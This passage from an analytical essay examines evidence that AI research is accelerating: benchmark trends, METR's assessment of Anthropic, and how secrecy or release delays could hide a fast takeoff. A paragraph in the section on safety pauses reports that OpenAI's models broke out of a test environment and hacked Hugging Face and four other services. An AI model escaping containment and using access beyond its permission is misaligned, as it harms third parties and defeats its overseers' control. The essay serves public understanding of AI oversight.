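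All these rates depend on how much improvement a point represents. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI capability has no good scale, because nobody can show that each extra point is the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. If that is right, benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much. Questions about acceleration would then have no clear answer, because any series of rising scores becomes a straight line if one stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

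The ECI is quite vulnerable to this objection. Its record-setting non-reasoning models score between 126 and 138, and its record-setting reasoning models between 137 and 162, so the two rates were measured on almost entirely different parts of the scale. If a point above 137 represented less than half as much improvement as a point below it, progress might have been steady. But rescaling can't change the order of the models. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and that month's best non-reasoning model scored 135.2, so o1 would be ahead on any rescaled version. The evidence that reasoning models brought a sudden gain is therefore stronger than the evidence that they changed the yearly rate.

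### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit because it compares models with the time people take to do the same tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads the horizon off that curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The last column below is calculated from the new doubling times.

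| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(For the earliest models, the new trend uses the old estimates.)

Growth is faster when measured from a later starting date, as expected if progress has sped up. But the estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had to estimate the times for the rest.

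ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that doubles every horizon leaves it unchanged. It could still be wrong if METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not rule out.

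Working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people two minutes turned out to be almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, the best models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. If time horizons had doubled at a constant rate, the difficulty of the tasks AI could do would have risen slowly during that period and faster after it. A straight line on METR's chart can therefore hide an acceleration as well as create the appearance of one.

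By the spring of 2026, models were reaching the limits of the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

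Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks resemble choosing what to research next, which an AI would have to do well to run AI research without people. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore make AI seem closer to running research on its own than it is.

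### Signs of a second speed-up

Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring of 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, but estimates of its score on the public ECI put it on trend. Todd thought Mythos was probably a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the product of an unusually large training run, since the model cost about five times as much to use.

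The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google, also accelerated, growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. This can happen even if each company grows at a constant rate. If one company has revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another has 10 and grows tenfold every year, their total goes from 100 to 370, then 1,810, then 12,430. The total's yearly growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold and then 6.9-fold.

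Todd also looked at the price of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year and then rose by 30% in four months. If AI systems become more valuable workers, companies should pay more for the chips that run them, so a lasting rise in price would fit a takeoff. A popular new product could also raise the price, but only for a short time. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell which kind of rise this was.

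Better evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on its version of the ECI since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4.

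METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the comparison period, which began before reasoning models existed. Anthropic did not release one until February 2025, so some of the increase could be the first speed-up reaching its models late. Even so, the estimate for all developers is broadly consistent with the steeper line through the latest ECI records.

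Scores from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that adding Anthropic's unreleased internal models rules out this explanation and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The internal scores do make a single jump less likely, but a year of data is too short to tell whether the rate rose once or is still rising.

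### Did AI cause it?

The main objection to crediting AI with the speed-up of 2024 is that coding agents were still too weak to have caused it, as nostalgebraist's argument about OpenAI and Anthropic implies. The most likely cause is large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. Companies had spent so little on it before that they could multiply the amount many times at modest cost. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does, so the gains should slow.

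This objection is convincing for 2024. It applies less to 2026, because researchers had capable agents by then and METR's estimate compares 2026 with a period that already includes most of the first speed-up. METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2.

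Outsiders cannot check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant, noting that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

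In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI would have to help researchers for the pace of progress to double. Cotra has colleagues at METR but did not work on the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and the growth of compute doesn't change, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
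2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast therefore require four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, it may have to be about tenfold.

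Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to tenfold. But anyone who doubts that AI makes researchers ten times as productive has reason to doubt either that progress has doubled or that AI is the cause. In the spring, Todd reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated a gain of only 1.6-fold, which would speed up progress about 1.2 times. The survey Todd discussed had given a fourfold gain for Mythos, and METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

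An experiment can avoid that bias. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released four months apart. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Fable 5 scores 7.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the ECI, so the gain is about 8% per point. This is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated from engineers' reports, and well below the 15% at which acceleration would sustain itself in their model. The pilot is not conclusive, because it tested only one well-defined task and the gain could be smaller on research that takes months and has no clear score. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the gain per point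 is growing.

### Anthropic's figures on AI-written code and research

In June 2026, Anthropic published several measures of how much AI contributes to its work. Claude was writing 80% of the company's code according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90% according to The Decoder. This share is weak evidence of speed, because it could approach 100% with no gain in output if engineers had Claude type the same programs they would have written themselves.

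The company's code output had also grown about eightfold. However, The State of AI reports that in a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold, half the growth in code output. Code is easy to count but varies in value, and to answer the poll, staff had to imagine how much they would have done without AI. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

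Thomas Kwa of METR considered what the eightfold rise implies for research. If researchers spend half their time on code, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, then even instant AI coding would let them finish only twice as many projects, so code output could only double. An eightfold rise means that the proportions are not fixed. People may be finding productive ways to replace other work with code, such as testing more ideas instead of thinking longer about a few. Or they may be writing code they once would have considered not worth the effort. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion drawn from this model.

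Anthropic also tested research judgment by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and comparing the next step Claude proposed with the one a human researcher chose. According to The Next Web, Claude did as well or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This measure is more relevant to takeoff than the amount of code written, because research consists largely of such decisions. But it tests single steps rather than whole research programmes, and Anthropic chose the moments itself. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

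### Why more code brings so few more releases

The best evidence on how much extra code is worth comes from the wider software industry. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who began to use AI tools with similar developers who had not. It took adoption dates from records of tool use, and so avoided the mistake that Renault and colleagues found in the study of preprints, which inferred adoption from output.

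AI's effect was smaller at each stage closer to a finished product. The table draws on the study's abstract and on reports by MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, and Quartz (2026).

| What one counts | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% (MIT Sloan) or 20% (Quartz) |
| Total use of apps | none |

The last row comes from a separate check of four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately. Software development appears to have sped up more than eightfold when measured by lines of code, but by less than a third when measured by releases.

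Demirer and colleagues explain this as a weak-link problem, in which human work such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code limits the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that they must always go together in fixed proportions. In a standard formula with equal weight on each, it gives

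output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3),

where AI effort and human effort both start at 1. If AI effort doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI effort rises without limit, output still rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result shows how an enormous increase in code can produce a gain in releases of the size that the study found.

Most public counts of AI research have the same problem. Developing a new model takes ideas, code, experiments and training runs, roughly in that order. When AI makes an early stage easier, counts of that stage's output rise even if the later stages don't keep up. The Decoder reports, for example, that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Papers are often a by-product of the early stages, while capability comes near the end, so capability is the better place to look for acceleration.

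But a bottleneck can also disappear. In the formula, output doubles if AI also takes over the human part and both kinds of effort double. Small gains in releases today are therefore poor evidence that gains will stay small. If AI learned to review code and choose experiments as well as people do, output could rise quickly after years in which only the early counts had changed.

### Tallies of results and lists of open problems

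Mathematics offers a way to count finished work, because a result is either proved or not. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. The total shows that AI can now produce new mathematics in quantity, but like a count of papers, it depends on what the compiler decides to include. Someone can turn one theorem into five by splitting it into special cases, and a system that tries thousands of unsolved questions will find some that are unsolved only because nobody had worked on them.

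A count of solved problems is harder to inflate when the list is fixed in advance, because nobody can add easy questions after seeing what AI can solve. Everyone can also see which problems are still open. Examples include the 23 problems David Hilbert named in 1900, the seven the Clay Mathematics Institute chose for its prizes in 2000, and Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems. Many capable people with good reason to try have failed to solve the best-known problems, so neglect does not explain why they stayed open.

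Lists of open problems still need checking, because a listed problem may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found published solutions that the list's maintainer had not known about. When a solution is new, it also matters how much of the argument came from people and how much computing power the search used.

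A single genuine solution to a famous problem is strong evidence of capability, because a system that could only recombine routine arguments would be very unlikely to find one. It is much weaker evidence of acceleration, because steady progress can lead to a sudden first solution, just as it can saturate a benchmark suddenly. Suppose a list has 28 problems with difficulties one point apart, starting at 170, and a model solves a problem once its ability reaches that level. If the best model starts at 156 and improves by 14 points a year, AI solves nothing in the first year, because even the easiest problem is too hard, then 14 problems in each of the next two years. A rise in solutions per year after that would be a sign of acceleration if the difficulties were evenly spaced, but nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone has solved it.

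A list of open mathematics problems is more informative about how fast mathematics itself is moving, because past solutions show how fast people solved such problems without AI. If mathematicians had solved one problem on the list every four years on average, and AI then helped to solve five in a year, the field would have made about twenty years of progress on that list in one year. Cotra measures takeoff in a similar way, but for physical technology, where a proof is seldom enough because someone still has to build and test the result.

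## How a fast takeoff could leave public counts unchanged

Papers, models, benchmark scores and proofs enter a count only when someone makes them public. A company whose AI had taken over its research could delay publishing them, so flat counts are weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than they seem.

The invented figures used earlier for a surge in papers can show how much secrecy weakens the evidence from a flat count. In that example, a flat count was 10% likely with acceleration and 20% likely without it, so seeing one lowered the probability of acceleration from 20% to 11%. Now suppose that half of all accelerations would happen inside companies that publish nothing about them, and that a flat count is 20% likely in those cases, the same as without acceleration. A flat count would then be 15% likely with acceleration overall, and seeing one would lower the probability only to 16%.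 If secrecy also removed papers from the count, making a flat count 30% likely with acceleration, seeing one would raise the probability from 20% to 27%.

### Automated research inside one company

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how a takeoff could happen with a fixed number of chips. A company develops AI that can do every task in AI research, and can then run copies of it on the chips used to train it. In early 2025, enough chips to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. The copies look for ways to improve AI software, which includes training methods, data and the tools around a model. Each improvement lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which then look for the next improvement. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months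 with human researchers, and guesses that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doubling time stays the same if *r* is 1. If the first doubling takes a month, five doublings make software 32 times as efficient in about 300 days when *r* is 0.7 and about 73 days when *r* is 3. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in the first case and 37% less time in the second. By Forethought's rough comparison, even the first case, a "fizzle", would improve AI systems in a year about as much as better software, better chips and bigger budgets together do now.

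Past data don't settle the value of *r*. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's best guess for AI software in general is 1 to 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because experiments also need chips. Still, it argues that experiments need fewer chips as software becomes more efficient, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But past researchers had more chips every year, and may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale. Those would run out if hardware stayed fixed, and Forethought accepts that the question is open.

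Another obstacle is that a new model can take months to train. Forethought's answer to this one is more convincing. A company that makes training 30 times as efficient can use a threefold gain to shorten the run and the remaining tenfold gain to make the model larger. Long training runs would then mostly delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### What outsiders would see, and when

Such a company would not need to hire. Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The number of authors in the field could stay flat while the amount of research multiplied. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* recommends watching spending on data centres, but that spending could also stay on trend if the gains came from software.

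The table uses Forethought's example of a company whose first doubling of efficiency takes two months and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. It adds an invented assumption that the company always releases its software four months after developing it. Before automation, efficiency doubled every six months. The table counts only complete doublings after automation.

| Months since full automation | Efficiency inside the company | Efficiency of the newest public model | Ratio |
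|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 128 | 2 | 64 |

The public trend continues unchanged for four months. In month six, outsiders see a doubling that took two months instead of six, which they could reasonably attribute to luck. The calculation reaches infinity in month eight. Physical limits would prevent that, so the last row illustrates the delay and is not a forecast.

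Benchmark scores would change when the company released a model or announced its results, and several tests might then saturate at once. The number of releases might not change, since a company can put a year's progress into one model as easily as into six. The company's papers would come last, if it wrote any. The number of papers from everyone else would keep rising or falling for unrelated reasons, including arXiv's cap on submissions.

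Companies do have a strong reason to release their models, because they need the money. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in less than two months after a slow start to the year, and credited the launch of GPT-5.6 in July (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). A company that hid its best models for years would lose customers to rivals and struggle to pay for chips. Delays of a few months are much more plausible, and in the table a few months are enough for a fast takeoff to leave public counts unchanged.

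### Findings and models that companies hold back

Companies already delay papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and several layers of approval (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models doing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

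A six-month embargo lowers the count only for the first six months, after which papers appear at the old rate. The choice of papers matters more, because a company that wants to protect its lead will hold back its most useful methods, which lowers the average value of what it publishes. The delay also matters in a takeoff. In the table above, a finding from the first day would be published when the company's software was already 16 times as efficient. Researchers elsewhere would have to work without the finding until then, so secrecy that hid one company's progress could also slow everyone else's.

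Companies also use models before the public can. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a select group of users and later released Fable, which has the same underlying abilities and more safeguards (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it was using its most capable models extensively inside the company and that they had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

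OpenAI published some evidence of the same gap that month. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "rapid progress in our internal research" but gives no figure. It also says that OpenAI had concluded by 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the model existed for at least 27 days before the public could use it. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, 27 days of progress is about one point, which is less than the error in a typical score. A delay of this length therefore hides little progress today, but it would hide about ten points if progress were ten times as fast.

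### Releases that governments and safety pauses delay

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It could therefore have slowed research as well as sales. Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. Officials soon let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, DW reports. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

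A tracker that records release dates would have missed this episode because Fable 5 had already come out. A measure of the best publicly available model would have fallen from 162.5 on the ECI to about 161.7, the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, and then recovered. Neither change would have reflected the pace of research.

The government's intervention also affected the release of GPT-5.6. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer the model only to organisations the government had vetted, and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. The general release followed on 9 July. A tracker could put GPT-5.6 in the second quarter or the third, depending on which release it counts, which matters when a company has only five or six releases a year. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw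 the case as a sign that the government was not singling out Anthropic. If every new model had to wait a month for approval, releases would dip once and then return to their old frequency, a month behind.

Companies also slow down by choice. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and held its largest planned run while smaller ones continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this perhaps the first public example of a leading company slowing a model down over cyber risks. OpenAI also held a significant number of training and evaluation jobs for its Astra model until they met stricter security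 requirements.

OpenAI still released three GPT-6 models in September, so the slowdown barely shows in a count of releases. Even a complete two-week halt to progress would leave the ECI only about half a point lower than it would otherwise have been. Longer or shared pauses would be easier to see. The leading companies have all signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If they agreed to delay releases together, the counts would fall across the whole industry, and someone unaware of the agreement might think AI progress had stalled.

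### When physicists stopped publishing on fission

Nuclear physics shows what can happen to a paper count when research becomes too important to publish. In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split, or fission, when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to share their fission results only with one another.

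*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) shows from letters and interviews that the plan nearly worked. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay a paper, and leading British physicists promised support. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined, partly because an inaccurate news release suggested that the main facts were already public. In April 1939 the group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

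After war began in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. American journals carried on until June 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded their editors to send every fission paper to a committee of physicists before publication, which let through only the harmless ones. That year physicists withheld Szilard's calculations for a reactor, Louis Turner's description of how to make the element later named plutonium, and a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The last result meant carbon could help sustain a chain reaction. German scientists got the measurement wrong and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

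Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched the journals in 1942. He found that Britain, the United States and Germany had published nothing on fission for two years, according to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026). He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The library says that Stalin promptly started a Soviet programme, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Flyorov also wrote to other officials and scientists. One of them, Sergei Kaftanov, later recalled the letters as an essential factor in the government's decision to resume uranium research in September 1942, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. By then, the government also had reports from Soviet spies on British work.

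Flyorov was right about the bomb, but his evidence was weaker than the story suggests. Britain and Germany were at war and withheld anything of military interest, so their fission papers would probably have stopped even without a bomb project. The lack of American papers was stronger evidence, since the United States did not enter the war until December 1941. The physicist Herbert York wrote in a book that the Soviets were also convinced in part by the lack of any American response to a fission discovery Flyorov had made in 1940. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog that quotes the book, gives the simpler explanation that Americans did not respond because the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Hitler.

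The silence also couldn't show how fast anyone was moving. When American papers stopped in 1940, there was no large bomb project yet, and physicists had organised the censorship without the government. German journals were just as quiet, but at the end of the war the Soviets found that the German project had not got very far. The missing papers showed that people took fission seriously, but readers could have guessed that from the earlier papers. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) had already urged military use of atomic energy, based on research mostly published abroad.

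A similar silence would be harder to notice in AI. Few laboratories worked on fission, so readers could tell when they stopped publishing. If an AI company that posted 1,000 papers a year stopped, arXiv would lose about 83 a month, or 0.2% of its submissions in October 2026. Someone following Flyorov's method would have to track particular companies and subjects. Even then, they would learn little from further silence, because companies already reveal so little about how they train their best models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for instance, left out the model's size and training method.

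The United States later had the same problem with the Soviet Union. Its estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb varied widely, and it learned of their first test, in August 1949, from a new long-range detection system. Holloway (1996) writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the test might have stayed secret without this system.

### Disclosures that would reveal more

For AI, the closest equivalent to such a detector would be measurements taken inside the companies. Forethought proposes that companies regularly measure their software progress and share the results with trusted third parties. For example, a company could report how much computing power it needs to train a model to a fixed standard, and how quickly that amount is falling. These measurements would track the feedback loop directly, even if the company published no papers and released no models.

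The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one is also informative:

gap = rate of progress × delay before release.

If progress is 14 ECI points a year and a company waits three months to release a model, the gap is 3.5 points. The gap doubles to 7 points if progress becomes twice as fast or if the company waits twice as long. Telling these cases apart would require the company to report when it developed each model as well as how the model scored.

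Figures on the computing power used for experiments would help show whether faster software progress comes from better research or bigger budgets. If that computing power doubles as progress speeds up, the extra spending may explain the change. If it stays flat, the researchers, human or AI, must be getting more out of each experiment. The share of research that AI does is harder to interpret, as Anthropic's published figures show, because a company can give AI more of the work without finishing it sooner. That share would be more useful alongside a record of internal use, such as how many chips run AI researchers and how many serve customers.

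Forethought also suggests that companies agree on a speed limit, such as five times the recent pace of software progress, and exceed it only with strong safeguards. If the recent doubling time were six months, the limit would be one doubling about every 36 days. A company whose first doubling after full automation took a month would already have exceeded the limit, so measurement would have to begin well before full automation.

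Current laws require much less, and neither California's frontier AI law, SB 53, nor the EU AI Act requires companies to report how fast their research is going. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations of training compute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both laws, also depends on compute thresholds. Forethought warns that fast software progress would soon make such thresholds outdated, since a company could train a much more capable model with the same computing power.

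The US government may learn more than the public does. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a process for voluntary review before release. But the benchmark would measure cyber ability rather than the speed of research. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it.

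There are good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing a training method gives it to competitors and hostile states. Publishing only a measurement can also be risky. The French result that alarmed governments in 1939 was a count of neutrons per fission, and Weart thinks that publishing the withheld measurement of carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Similarly, a company that announced it had tripled the pace of its research by automating it would show its rivals that automation works, and they might rush to copy it.

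Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still have sent their papers to journals, which would have recorded the date and delayed printing while trusted laboratories read the manuscripts. AI companies could similarly file dated measurements with an outside body, which would publish them later or announce only that a company had passed an agreed limit. METR's assessment of Anthropic already works somewhat like this, with a public estimate and redacted evidence. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has also called for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development. Verification would require measurements of this kind from every leading company, and Szilard's plan failed because one laboratory declined to join.
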